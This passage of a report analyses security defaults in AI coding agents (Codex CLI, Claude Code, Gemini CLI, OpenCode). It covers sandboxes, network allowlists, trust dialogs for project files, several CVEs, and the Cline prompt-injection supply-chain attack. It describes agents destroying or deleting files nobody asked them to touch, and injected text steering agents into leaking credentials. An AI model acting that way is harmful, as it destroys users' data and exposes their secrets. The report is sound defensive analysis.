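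An agent can destroy files without running a deletion command. In July 2025, a Gemini CLI user asked the agent to move a folder's contents to a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, the model continued as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. A check that looks only for deletions would have allowed these moves. A year later, Gemini CLI's sandbox was still off by default.

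### Whether users chose the risk

The argument for holding users responsible is that the names of these options warn of the danger, and a developer who uses them has declined protection that was already there or easy to add. OpenAI put "danger" in the name of one setting, and Anthropic put "dangerously" in the name of its flag. Shumer came close to accepting this argument when he warned others never to give GPT-5.6 full permissions on a device that matters.

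A more specific version is that the way people word their requests causes the deletions. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) reports five months of work in bypass modes without one unrequested deletion, and suggests that the prompt is the likely cause whenever someone else loses files. The forum thread gives this some support, because two of the users had asked Codex to clean something up.

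But one person's clean record is weak evidence about a rare event. If one user in a thousand lost files this way over five months, the other 999 could all report no losses. The theory also doesn't fit the other cases. Lemos asked for test data, and OpenAI's own employee named the three machines to delete. Better wording, such as an explicit ban on touching anything else, might have helped, but people can't be expected to list everything they don't want destroyed.

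In *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, Docker blames the architecture, rather than the user or the model, because it gives the agent's commands all of the developer's permissions. Docker makes container software, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It also overstates the case by saying that agents have no step at which a human approves a command, which is true of bypass modes but not of Claude Code's Manual mode.

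People often turn off protection because it gets in their way, which is the stronger reply to the argument that they chose to work without it. OpenAI itself named the friction of approvals as a reason users switch to Full Access, and about a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The clearest individual case is the Windows user who lost 240 GB. The Windows sandbox was still new and unreliable, and it made even creating a file awkward. Full Access was the obvious way out, so it seems wrong to treat this as a free choice between safety and speed.

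The reply is weaker for Shumer. On a Mac, he could have turned off every prompt and kept a working sandbox, though the sandbox would have blocked some useful work, such as downloading packages. But OpenAI had invited him to try Ultra mode, and long sessions with several sub-agents are hard to supervise or interrupt with prompts. It is unclear whether OpenAI also encouraged him to use Full Access.

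No one has measured how many people would stop using bypass modes if the defaults were less annoying. Reported losses can't be used to estimate that number, and they probably make the sandbox look a little safer than it is. Someone who loses a few files inside a project can usually restore them from version control and has no reason to post about it, unlike someone who loses a home directory.

Some developers who want to keep working without prompts have added their own checks. Vaughan describes three, each using a hook, a small program the harness runs before carrying out a command. One, cc-safety-net, supports seven agents, and another, Destructive Command Guard, has fifty sets of detection rules. These tools suit people who know they need them, but a check the vendor builds into the bypass mode also covers the user who turned on Full Access in frustration and never thought about it again.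 Neither kind of check would have reliably saved Lemos's database, because clearing out test data is normal and the command alone may not show that the data is real.

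## Network access and listening servers

Passwords and private code usually leave a machine over the network, and hostile web pages arrive the same way, so an agent with open network access can read an attacker's instructions and send out private data in one session. The developer can't undo such a leak by restoring a backup, as they could with a deleted file.

An agent sends data when it requests a web page, as well as when it uploads a file, because the site's owner can see which address the agent asked for.

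Some coding agents run a server, a program that waits for other programs to connect and give it instructions. Limits on outgoing connections do not protect the server from incoming ones. OpenCode used to start such a server on every launch without requiring a password, so a malicious website could run commands on the developer's machine.

### Ways to limit outgoing access

The strictest limit blocks all network connections from the commands an agent runs. This avoids having to judge which sites are safe, but it also blocks package downloads, which most projects need at some point.

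A less strict approach lets commands contact only permitted domains, such as `example.com`. A filtering proxy, a program that handles all the commands' traffic, usually enforces this by refusing connections to other destinations.

A deny rule for a download program such as `curl` is a poor way to restrict network access because, as Anthropic warns, it matches a command only as written.

Web search needs its own control, because an agent's search tool may not run as a command. A vendor can serve results from a stored copy of the web, so the agent never contacts the site. The site's owner then learns nothing from the search, and an attacker cannot put up a page and have the agent read it a minute later. The stored copy may still contain hostile text, and OpenAI advises users to treat its cached results as untrusted.

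### Codex's network defaults

Codex CLI keeps local commands offline by default and prompts the user when one needs a connection. The user can turn on network access with one setting, but that setting allows connections to every destination. To restrict access, the user also has to turn on Codex's filtering proxy, which is off by default and has no effect while the network is off.

Once it is running, the proxy blocks all traffic until the user allows a domain, and a rule blocking a domain always overrides one allowing it. The proxy also blocks connections to the developer's own machine and private network unless the user makes an exception. Codex looks up each site's address before connecting and blocks the connection if the lookup fails or times out. OpenAI calls this check best-effort because a domain name can pass it and then resolve to a different address when the connection opens.

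Codex's newer permission profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as a beta feature, also keep the network off unless the user enables it.

The cloud version of Codex runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container can go online to install the project's dependencies. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. Passwords and keys that the user has stored for the task are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts.

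This order protects well against prompt injection, because the model never has the stored secrets and has no network access by default. It protects less against hostile packages, because a package that runs code on installation would do so in the phase when both the secrets and the network are available.

OpenAI turned web search on by default for local tasks in January 2026, using its stored index. This loosened the default because the agent now reads text from the web without the user enabling search, but using stored results limited the added risk. The code change, which OpenAI merged around 26 January, cites an experiment as its background. No available evidence connects the change to a vulnerability or a loss.

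Full Access, which switches the search to live results, also exposes the agent to pages that an attacker can change at any moment.

### OpenAI's policy for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the limits the company sets for its own employees. Codex can reach expected destinations without an approval prompt, cannot reach some others, and needs approval for any unfamiliar domain. The sample configuration allows OpenAI's own sites and Microsoft's login page, and blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text.

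Administrators also prevent employees from switching to live search or Full Access. Codex logs each connection that the proxy allows or denies, and OpenAI uses the logs to find where the policy blocks or prompts too often.

The policy is looser than the public default in two ways. Codex may reach permitted sites without a prompt, and it may connect to servers on the employee's own machine. The sample rules also let a few commands run without approval outside the sandbox, where the domain list would not restrict them. One of these commands reads logs from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers.

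The policy is probably a better compromise for daily work than either of Codex's settings, which allow all network access or none. But a developer who installs Codex at home does not get it. Someone has to write the list, keep it current and decide what to do about sites that are only partly trustworthy.

### Agents that leave the network open

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode put no firm limit on a command's network access by default. They differ in the checks before a command starts and the limits a user can add.

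| Agent | Default network limit on commands | Default check before a command runs | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Blocked | Prompt to go online | Proxy with a domain list |
| Claude Code | None | Classifier in auto mode; prompt in Manual | Sandbox with permitted and denied domains |
| Gemini CLI | None | Prompt | Sandbox with rules for network hosts |
| OpenCode 2 | None | None | Rules that prompt or deny; an outside container |

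Claude Code's web-fetching tool, WebFetch, usually passes the page to a separate model call and gives the main model only the answer. Hostile instructions on the page can then mislead the main model only if they carry over into that answer. This does not stop data from leaving in the request itself, which reaches the site before the separate call processes the page.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. A command that can rewrite certain files may get around a network block, and one with open network access can send out anything it can read. Claude Code's optional sandbox lets users specify which sites commands may contact.

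Anthropic has since made the network limits easier to adjust. Under 17 April 2026, Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a setting for denied domains, which lets a user permit a group of sites but exclude one of them. Anthropic (2026) later announced, in its week 30 notes, a setting that turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits, which could suit someone whose container already protects the files.

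OpenCode has the most permissive defaults of the four. OpenCode's *Permissions* lists the defaults for version 2, which allow almost every action without a prompt, including shell commands, web searches and fetching any page. The only exception is reading `.env` files. Shell commands run with the user's own network access, according to OpenCode's documentation. A user can block the web-fetching tool with a rule, but shell commands could still download pages.

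OpenCode version 2 also no longer prompts by default before a tool accesses files outside the project, as version 1 did. The agent can therefore read private files elsewhere on the machine and send them out without a prompt. According to OpenCode's *Changelog*, version 1 now offers users an upgrade that keeps their settings. But someone who relied on the old default and never wrote a rule for it would lose the prompt by upgrading.

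The same changelog describes a browser built into the desktop app since v2.4.0. Users can import their logins from Chrome, Firefox and other browsers, and the agent can read and operate the same pages. A malicious page that misled the agent might then gain access to the user's accounts as well as their files.

OpenCode's security policy describes the permission system as a feature that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing, not as protection against these risks, and recommends a container or virtual machine for real isolation. The policy is candid, but many people will install the program without reading it.

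### When a permitted domain is the problem

A domain allowlist works only if everything on the permitted sites is safe to contact. Two vulnerabilities in Claude Code involved the built-in list of sites that its WebFetch tool could contact without a permission prompt.

In the earlier flaw, Claude Code's check did not compare domain names strictly enough, so the agent could accept an attacker's domain as trusted and contact it without the user's consent. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) lists v1.0.111 as the fixed version.

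In the later case, CVE-2026-54316, the check worked as designed, but the list of approved sites was too broad. Anthropic had approved all of `huggingface.co`, a site where people share AI models and data, including pages that strangers controlled. An attacker who got hostile text into a session could make Claude Code send private data out through the site without prompting the user. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists files, environment variables and command output among the data at risk.

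The approval applied even if the user had restricted the agent's tools with a command-line option. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in v2.1.163. OSV published the entry on 23 June 2026 and rates its severity 6.0 (medium). An attacker first had to get text into the model's input. The flaw could expose data but not change it.

Claude Code's sandbox would probably not have helped, because it limits the tool that runs shell commands, and WebFetch is a separate tool. A user who had restricted every shell command could still have lost data through the approved site.

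Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* describes the mistake as an approval without restrictions on the path, the part of an address after the site's name. Narrower approvals would help, but Codex's domain rules also work by site name. An example in OpenAI's documentation permits all of `*.github.com`, where millions of people publish files. Developers need GitHub for ordinary work, so they can't easily leave it off the list of allowed sites. A short list still reduces the number of places data can go, but a determined attacker will look for an allowed site that accepts public contributions.

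### OpenCode's local server

OpenCode has two main parts, a terminal interface and a server that does the work. Other programs can also connect to the server, as OpenCode's code editor plugins do.

By default, OpenCode's server listens at `127.0.0.1`, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. A web browser is one of those programs, and a web page can make it send requests to the server. Browsers normally restrict what a page can do with a server that belongs to someone else, but OpenCode's server lifted that restriction for every website.

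Each time the user opened OpenCode, it started a server that had no password. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), any program on the machine, or any website the user visited, could run commands with the user's full rights. The server accepted commands directly, so an attack did not depend on the model making a mistake. GitHub's *GHSA-VXW4-WV6M-9HHH* (2026) adds that the reporter confirmed the website attack in Firefox, and that recent versions of Chrome might ask the user first.

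The reporter emailed the project on 17 November 2025 and got no reply. The CVE entry appeared eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026, with a severity score of 8.8. The attack was easy and needed no login, but the victim had to do something first, such as open a malicious page. Neither OSV nor GitHub mentions a known victim.

A maintainer who posts as thdxr replied publicly that the address was "from a different repo and not monitored". thdxr faulted the project for having no security policy in its main repository and attributed the failure to their own inexperience. The maintainer added that the developers had fixed the problem as soon as they heard about it and were receiving hundreds of issue reports a day.

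The explanation is plausible, but the reporter did nothing wrong. According to GitHub's advisory, the address came from the security policy of another OpenCode repository. It was reasonable to expect someone to read a message sent there.

#### What each version fixed

OSV lists the vulnerability as fixed in v1.0.216. That version blocked access from ordinary websites, but the server still started on every launch without a password. Other programs on the machine could therefore still use it, which OSV's description includes as part of the vulnerability. A developer who read the entry and updated could reasonably have thought the whole problem was fixed.

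The default changed in v1.1.10, which stopped starting the server unless the user enabled it.

| Version | State of the server | Who could still run commands through it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.0.216 | On at every launch, no password | Any website and any local program |
| 1.0.216 | On at every launch, no password | Local programs and pages served from the user's own machine |
| 1.1.10 | Off unless the user enables it | The same, while the server is on |
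| 1.1.15 | Off unless enabled; password optional | The same, if the user sets no password |
| OpenCode 2 | Background server starts automatically, with a random password | Programs that have the password |

For most users, v1.1.10 was the more important fix because it left the server off by default, so they didn't need a password to protect it. Users who turned the server on were little safer than they had been with v1.0.216. At first, OpenCode also didn't show that the server was running, so a user could turn it on for one task and forget about it.

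The risk from local programs is smaller than the risk from websites. A malicious program running under the developer's account can delete or copy files without OpenCode. The server added more risk from programs with fewer rights, such as one run by another user on a shared computer or a command in another agent's sandbox. Codex's proxy blocks local connections by default, which would keep such a command from reaching the server, but OpenAI's policy for its own staff allows these connections.

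OpenCode's documentation for version 1 is confusing about the new default. Its *Server* page still describes a server that starts whenever the user runs the program. According to *Does a local server boot up when using the CLI?*, an answer based on the source code, an ordinary launch opens no network server. The interface communicates directly with a worker inside the program unless the user asks for a port or network address. Perhaps the documentation calls that worker a server.

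#### Passwords, first optional and then automatic

Release 1.1.15 came out on 12 January, the same day as the CVE entry, according to Learn OpenCode's *v1.1.15* (2026). OpenCode's release notes list password authentication among the changes, but the user had to set the password. Without one, the server still ran and accepted commands from anyone who could reach it, although the security policy describes a warning in that case.

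Under the policy, users are also responsible for securing any server they enable, and nothing the server can do counts as a vulnerability. This is easier to defend than the original arrangement, because users now have to turn the server on. With that exclusion, though, someone harmed through an open server might never get a CVE number for the problem.

A week later, barrersoftware, which publishes a modified version of OpenCode, proposed a complete fix for the missing authentication. A maintainer rejected it within three hours, saying it would break existing workflows, but promised to "flip the behavior in a larger update". In response, barrersoftware argued that compatibility never justifies leaving a vulnerability open. It was also promoting its own version as the secure alternative, because the server in that version generates a password if the user has not set one.

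The larger update arrived as OpenCode 2. It again starts a background server automatically, as OpenCode's *Troubleshooting* explains, and several sessions can share that server. In the development code as of 30 June 2026, OpenCode generates a long random password for the server (OpenCode's *daemon.ts*, 2026). It saves the password in a file that other users' accounts cannot read, and the interface logs in automatically.

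This default is much better than asking users to choose a password, because it also protects people who don't know the server exists. But it doesn't protect the server from other programs running under the developer's account. OpenChamber, a separate interface for OpenCode, can connect to the shared server by reading its address and password from OpenCode's files, and a malicious program with the same rights could do so too.

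The vulnerability clearly caused the first two changes. The developers added the automatic password months later, when a major new version let them break old workflows. Until then, users who enabled the server in version 1 had to protect it themselves.

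## Trust in project files and unattended runs

OpenCode's open server let an attacker run commands without involving the model. A project's configuration files can also let an attacker do this. Coding agents read many of these files at startup, so a developer who opens a stranger's project may run that stranger's code before typing a request.

### What a project's files can do

The most direct risk comes from helper programs. Many agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to outside tools such as a database or a code checker. A local MCP server is an ordinary program that the agent starts on the developer's machine, and a project file can specify which program to start. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that the server can read login keys and other projects before the model does any reasoning.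 Hooks, which agents can run at moments such as the start of a session, carry a similar risk.

Some environment variables determine which program runs or what extra code it loads, so a file that seems to contain only values can still be dangerous. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that any program can give a variable this effect, so a list of dangerous variables will always be incomplete.

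Project settings can also add allow rules, though these have no effect until the model makes a matching tool call.

Attackers already use project files to run malicious code. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download malicious projects and trust them in VS Code, which then ran a task from the project. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

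### What folder trust holds back

Gemini CLI scans a new folder before asking whether the user trusts it. The trust dialog lists the project's custom commands, MCP servers and hooks, and warns about settings that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. The user can also trust the parent folder, which covers every project inside it, including any added later.

If the user declines to trust a folder, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and `.env` files and connects to no MCP servers, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. It prompts before every tool call, even if automatic approval is on. It also stops loading custom commands that the user wrote for all projects, which gives people a reason to click "trust" on a folder they know little about.

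Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether folder trust is on by default. *Trusted Folders* describes it as off, but *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists it as on. The second is probably right, because *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) announce that v0.24.0 made folders untrusted by default in January 2026.

In an untrusted project, Codex CLI ignores the whole `.codex` folder, including its settings, hooks and command rules. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it ignores some project settings even in a trusted project. For example, a project file cannot redirect the user's credentials or choose a program to run for notifications.

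*MCP Security in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex's trust model as a meaningful boundary since the vulnerability CVE-2025-61260. But in spring 2026, an untrusted project could still load hooks and command rules. OpenAI found this gap and fixed it in v0.122.0 for projects that contain those files but no main configuration file. The public part of OpenAI's description of the change, in copies of the commit log, explains the security problem but mentions no attack.

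### What the trust dialog tells the user

In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, Utevsky's study of trust dialogs in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *TrustFall* reports that all four preselect the option to trust a project's folder and start the project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepts. A user who presses Enter out of habit therefore starts those servers.

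Gemini CLI's dialog names each MCP server, Cursor CLI's warns about MCP servers in general, and the other two don't mention them.

Utevsky argues that Claude Code's trust dialog has become worse. Before version 2.1, it included a warning that the project's MCP file could run code, and an option to trust the folder with MCP turned off. The newer dialog has the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code can execute files in the folder, but no warning that a server may start at once and read files elsewhere on the machine.

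Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, as it did with GhostApproval. It argued that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, including its MCP servers. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but says the dialog doesn't give users enough information to consent.

The objection is a good one, because if a single answer authorises everything, the question should at least mention the programs that are about to start. Anthropic already treats another risky setting with more care. When a project tries to turn on bypassPermissions, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the extra warning is defence in depth. That explains the difference, but an MCP server can do harm sooner than bypassPermissions can, because it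 doesn't depend on the model acting first.

Restoring the old warning might not help many people, though, judging by how Anthropic's testers answered prompts. Utevsky also recommends requiring users to enable project servers separately, which would protect more of the people who press Enter without reading.

Anthropic had fixed three related vulnerabilities in the preceding months, which Utevsky lists.

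| Vulnerability | What a project's settings could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 (October 2025) | Start MCP servers before the user answered the trust dialog | v1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 (January 2026) | Redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server | v2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 (March 2026) | Skip the trust dialog by turning on bypassPermissions | v2.1.53 |

In all three cases, a disclosed vulnerability led to a tighter limit on project settings. But each fix was narrow, and Anthropic did not change the settings that approve a project's MCP servers.

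Claude Code lets company administrators lock settings centrally so that a project can't approve its own servers. Adversa AI's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security that his company had not often seen customers configure this securely.

### Trust that outlasts the files

A project can be safe when a user trusts it and become dangerous later. A developer might trust a team project in January. In July, someone with a stolen password edits the file that names the project's MCP server so that it names a different program. When the developer downloads the latest changes and opens the agent, the agent starts the new program without asking for approval.

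*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by Mindgard, another security company, describes this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Mindgard reported it to the three vendors in February 2026, and all of them closed the reports as not a bug. Google labelled the issue "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". OpenAI classed it as informational, and its reviewer argued that the user had already trusted the repository and that prompting again after every change could cause approval fatigue.

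Mindgard replies that MCP settings and hooks rarely change once a project is set up, so most users would see no such prompts in an ordinary week. It proposes that the agent store a fingerprint of the relevant files when the user trusts them, and ask again only if the fingerprint changes. Mindgard has the stronger case. Cursor fixed a similar flaw in 2025, thirteen days after its disclosure, and VS Code asks users to confirm trust when an MCP server's configuration changes.

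Codex now does something similar for hooks. According to Datadog, v0.129.0 began storing a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipping the hook until the user reviews it, and v0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Datadog presumes OpenAI was responding to the danger of malicious hooks. No source connects the change to Mindgard's report.

On 3 August 2026, Datadog published two ways for a trusted project to run programs without using hooks, which now receive more attention. In Codex, a trusted project's MCP servers started immediately, without the second review that hooks get. In Claude Code, environment variables set by a trusted project could change which program ran when the agent collected information about the project at startup. Neither method required the model to respond or the user to approve a command.

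Codex's hook review also has a gap because the fingerprint covers the hook's definition but not any script the definition refers to. An attacker who can edit that script can do so without triggering another review.

Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without important passwords. Datadog sells a product that detects such attacks, but developers can follow this advice without buying it. Codex's sandbox gives less protection here than users may expect, because it limits the commands the model asks to run, and Codex itself started Datadog's test server when it opened the project.

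Mindgard also warned that a trusted project could influence Codex's sandbox mode, approval policy, notification program and choice of model provider. OpenAI's documentation now lists the notification program and model provider among the settings that project files cannot change, but not the sandbox mode or approval policy. OpenAI may have blocked some settings after February, or Mindgard may have overstated what was possible.

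### Gemini CLI's automatic trust in headless mode

All these dialogs need somebody to answer them, and in headless mode nobody can. Many headless runs also happen on servers that hold valuable passwords. A common example is GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a project. A workflow might start an agent to review each pull request or label each new issue, and on a public project strangers can submit both.

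Until April 2026, Gemini CLI deliberately trusted every folder in headless runs, where no user is present to answer a trust prompt. In February, galz10 (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed detecting more kinds of headless run. According to an automated summary of the change, such runs skip the trust prompt "as intended". The same contributor had worked on the January change that made folders untrusted by default for interactive users.

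Google reversed the headless default after two security researchers reported it through its bug bounty programme. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the advisory of 24 April, which describes two faults:

- In headless mode, Gemini CLI loaded a project's settings and environment variables without anyone having trusted the folder. A stranger's pull request could therefore run code on the build server.
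- In YOLO mode, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on shell commands. If a maintainer allowed only `echo`, which prints text, the model could still run any command.

The first fault could be exploited without any mistake by the model, while the second required a successful prompt injection, for example through the text of an issue. The second fault was arguably more misleading, because the maintainer had written a limit and had good reason to think it worked.

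The advisory has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. An attacker needed no login and no help from a user, and the damage could extend beyond Gemini CLI. The advisory mentions no known victim. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* also lists the advisory as CVE-2026-12537.

Version 0.39.1 fixed both faults. Headless runs now need an explicit decision to trust the folder, and YOLO mode now enforces the list of allowed commands. Google warned that the change could break existing workflows. This is the clearest case here of a project reversing a default because of a disclosed vulnerability.

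Gemini CLI took longer to apply the rule everywhere. In July, v0.53.0 began enforcing folder trust in the part of the tool that lets other agents connect to it. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another correction to headless trust in v0.64.0, released in October.

### What a maintainer had to decide

Suppose a public project uses Google's official GitHub Action to have Gemini CLI review pull requests. By default, the action runs the latest version of Gemini CLI, so the maintainer gets the fix without doing anything and may learn of it when the workflow fails. If the maintainer has pinned the version to keep builds predictable, the workflow keeps running and stays vulnerable until somebody changes the version.

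The maintainer first has to work out who can influence what the agent reads. If only trusted colleagues can open pull requests, Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* allows the maintainer to set an environment variable that marks the folder as trusted. The workflow then loads the project's settings as before.

If strangers can open pull requests, Google asks the maintainer to reduce the possible damage first:

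- Give the workflow's GitHub token, the temporary credential it uses to act on the project, as few permissions as possible.
- Have a maintainer start each review by hand, and avoid running reviews on forks (other people's copies of the project).
- Allow only a few tools, preferably ones that list, read and search files.

After that, the maintainer sets the same variable.

The second path is less safe than it sounds because nothing checks that the maintainer did the hardening. A maintainer rushing to fix a broken build can skip it, set the variable and get the old behaviour back. However, the decision is now visible in the workflow file, where a colleague or an auditor can question it.

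The variable also covers both issue labeling and pull request review, which carry different risks. When the agent labels issues, the folder usually contains the maintainers' own code and only the issue text comes from a stranger, so trusting the folder is reasonable. When it reviews a pull request, the folder may also contain the stranger's configuration. A maintainer might then prefer that the agent ignore the project's configuration, as Gemini CLI does when interactive users decline to trust a folder. But Google's documentation describes no such option for headless runs, where Gemini CLI exits with an error if the folder is untrusted.

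Last, the maintainer has to check the list of allowed commands. A workflow that used YOLO mode may have relied on commands that were never on its list. These now fail, and Google warns that they may fail silently, so the maintainer has to read the output to confirm that the agent did its job, even if the workflow is marked as passed.

Google made the upgrade slightly harder by naming the variable `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the advisory and `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the later guidance and documentation. If only the longer name works, a maintainer who copied the name from the advisory would have set a variable that did nothing.

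### Unattended runs in Claude Code and Codex

Adversa AI's May report found a similar problem in Claude Code. Anthropic's official GitHub Action runs the agent without a terminal, so the trust dialog never appears. Utevsky reports that the action also enables the project's MCP servers automatically. A pull request could therefore add a server that starts on the build machine and reads any credentials available there.

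Anthropic's defence of its interactive dialog doesn't work well for headless runs, because nobody has agreed to anything. The maintainer can't have reviewed a pull request that didn't exist yet, even if setting up the workflow could count as consent. Utevsky advises maintainers to run Claude Code headlessly only on code somebody has already reviewed, and to keep production passwords off the machines that run it.

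OpenAI tightened the default for unattended Codex runs on 13 November 2026. Since v0.169.0, `codex exec` keeps a project's configuration and MCP servers off in an untrusted folder, even when the user has chosen the sandbox mode that allows writing in the project. Releasebot lists this as a bug fix. The wording suggests that choosing this mode used to turn on the project's configuration, so users who wanted Codex to edit files also enabled the project's MCP servers, perhaps without knowing it.

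Users who want the configuration can pass OpenAI's `--trust` flag, which saves the decision, whereas Gemini CLI's `--skip-trust` flag lasts for one session. This makes little difference on a build server that is wiped after each job. On a machine that stays in use, a script that passes `--trust` once leaves the folder trusted, so a later change to the project's MCP settings could start a program without a new trust decision.

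The three agents now respond differently when nobody has trusted the folder.

| Agent | Headless run in a folder nobody has trusted |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Stops with an error |
| Codex CLI | Continues without the project's configuration |
| Claude Code, official GitHub Action (May 2026) | Continues and starts the project's MCP servers |

Codex's default looks like the best of these for reviewing strangers' code, because the job still runs and the maintainer has less reason to declare trust just to fix a broken build.

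OpenAI's release notes give no reason for the change, and no source links it to any of the earlier reports. It would not have fixed the problems Mindgard and Datadog found, because those concern folders the user has already trusted. It is closer to the problems described in the Gemini CLI advisory and in Adversa AI's finding about automated builds. OpenAI may have learned from those two reports, but it may equally have found the bug itself.

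### The Cline release of February 2026

An unattended agent can also be misled when all of a project's files are trustworthy. This happened through the issue tracker of Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow that sorted new issues automatically, according to a post-mortem quoted by skybrian (2026). The workflow ran Claude Code, not Cline. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the agent could run shell commands and edit files, and that any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue.

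The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in an issue's title could redirect the agent in Cline's issue-sorting workflow. That workflow shared stored files with the workflow that published new versions of Cline, so an attacker who controlled the sorting workflow could reach the publishing workflow's credentials (Willison, 2026).

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem*, Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

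Cline maintains in its post-mortem that the release delivered no malicious code because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) classifies it as malicious code. That seems more accurate for a package that secretly installs another agent, even if the attacker could have done far worse.

The developers had removed the vulnerable workflow before the attack, but isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* reports that they had not revoked the exposed credential, so it still worked. Willison also faults them for not acting promptly on the bug report.

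After the attack, Cline revoked the credential and switched its publishing to OpenID Connect, which lets the publishing workflow prove its identity for each release without a stored, long-lived password that someone could steal. The available accounts mention no change to the defaults of the Cline agent, which was not at fault.

Folder trust would not have prevented this attack, because the hostile text was in an issue, not in the project's files. Giving the sorting agent fewer tools would have helped more, since it didn't need a shell to read and label issues.

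## Why vendors tighten or loosen defaults

The table lists ten changes with reasonably firm dates, either to security defaults or to the checks that remain in a bypass mode. A change narrows a default if the agent can then do less without asking the user, and widens it if the agent can do more. "Timing only" marks a link that no vendor has confirmed.

| Date | Change | What runs unasked | Incident before it | Delay | Did the vendor name the cause? |
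|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 12 January 2026 | OpenCode stops starting its server at every launch | Narrowed | Private report of 17 November 2025 | Under 8 weeks | Yes |
| January 2026 | Gemini CLI treats new folders as untrusted in interactive use | Narrowed | None known | – | No |
| About 26 January 2026 | Codex CLI turns on web search from a stored index | Widened | None known | – | No; the code change cites an experiment |
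| April 2026 | Gemini CLI stops trusting every folder in headless runs | Narrowed | Reports through Google's bug bounty programme | Unknown | Yes |
| 16 July 2026 | Codex CLI recognises more forms of forced deletion | Narrowed | Deleted files, reported from 10 July | 6 days | Timing only |
| August 2026 | Codex CLI checks deletion targets and removes an accidental route into Full Access | Narrowed | The same deletions | About a month | Yes |
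| 14 August and 28 September 2026 | Claude Code starts sessions in auto mode, first for individuals and teams, then for Enterprise and API customers | Widened | None known | – | Yes: users approve prompts by habit |
| 20 August 2026 | Codex CLI retires its "untrusted" approval policy and its list of safe commands | Both | Pillar Security's July finding about that list | About a month | Timing only |
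| Late August 2026 | Codex CLI's sandbox denies access to paths it cannot check | Narrowed | None known | – | No |
| 13 November 2026 | Unattended Codex runs ignore project configuration in untrusted folders | Narrowed | Gemini CLI's advisory (April) and Adversa AI's report (May) | About 6 months | Timing only |

Seven of the ten changes only narrowed what an agent could do without asking, and vendors tied three of those to an incident. Neither of the two changes that only widened it followed a known incident.

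These counts are a poor guide to whether defaults are getting tighter or looser overall. Vendors usually publish an advisory when they fix a vulnerability, but they may loosen a default without announcing it. OpenCode 2's removal of the prompt for files outside the project is not in the table because that change has no firm date. The changes also affected very different numbers of people. Auto mode reached most new Claude Code sessions, while the deletion checks matter mainly to Codex users in Full Access.

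Calling auto mode a widening is also debatable. OpenAI argues that Auto-review only changes who answers a request, and the same argument applies to auto mode. The table counts it as a widening because a Claude Code user who had stayed in Manual mode now sees far fewer questions.

### Disclosure and severity scores

Google reversed Gemini CLI's headless default in response to private reports from two researchers, and perhaps also because it knew it would have to publish something. The advisory's maximum severity score can't have been the reason, because the advisory already listed the fixed version.

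OpenCode's history is similar. Its developers had already turned the HTTP server off by default when the GitHub Advisory Database published *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) on 13 January, with a severity score of 8.8. They released an optional password on the day the CVE entry came out, and publicity may have sped up that release.

The Codex deletions in July had no CVE number, severity score or attacker, yet OpenAI shipped the first related change within six days, the shortest delay in the table. Similar losses in March also had no score but led to no known change, so a score can't explain the difference. Many more people heard about the July losses, and OpenAI could trace them to a particular mistake, which would have made a fix easier.

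Publicity seems to influence vendors' defaults more than the number attached to a flaw does, at least when users lose files. For vulnerabilities, a private report can be enough to prompt a change if it reaches someone who can act on it.

### Impatience with prompts

Trębacz and colleagues state OpenAI's position in the heading "Approval friction harms security". If people bypass constant prompts, a looser default that they keep could protect them better than a stricter one.

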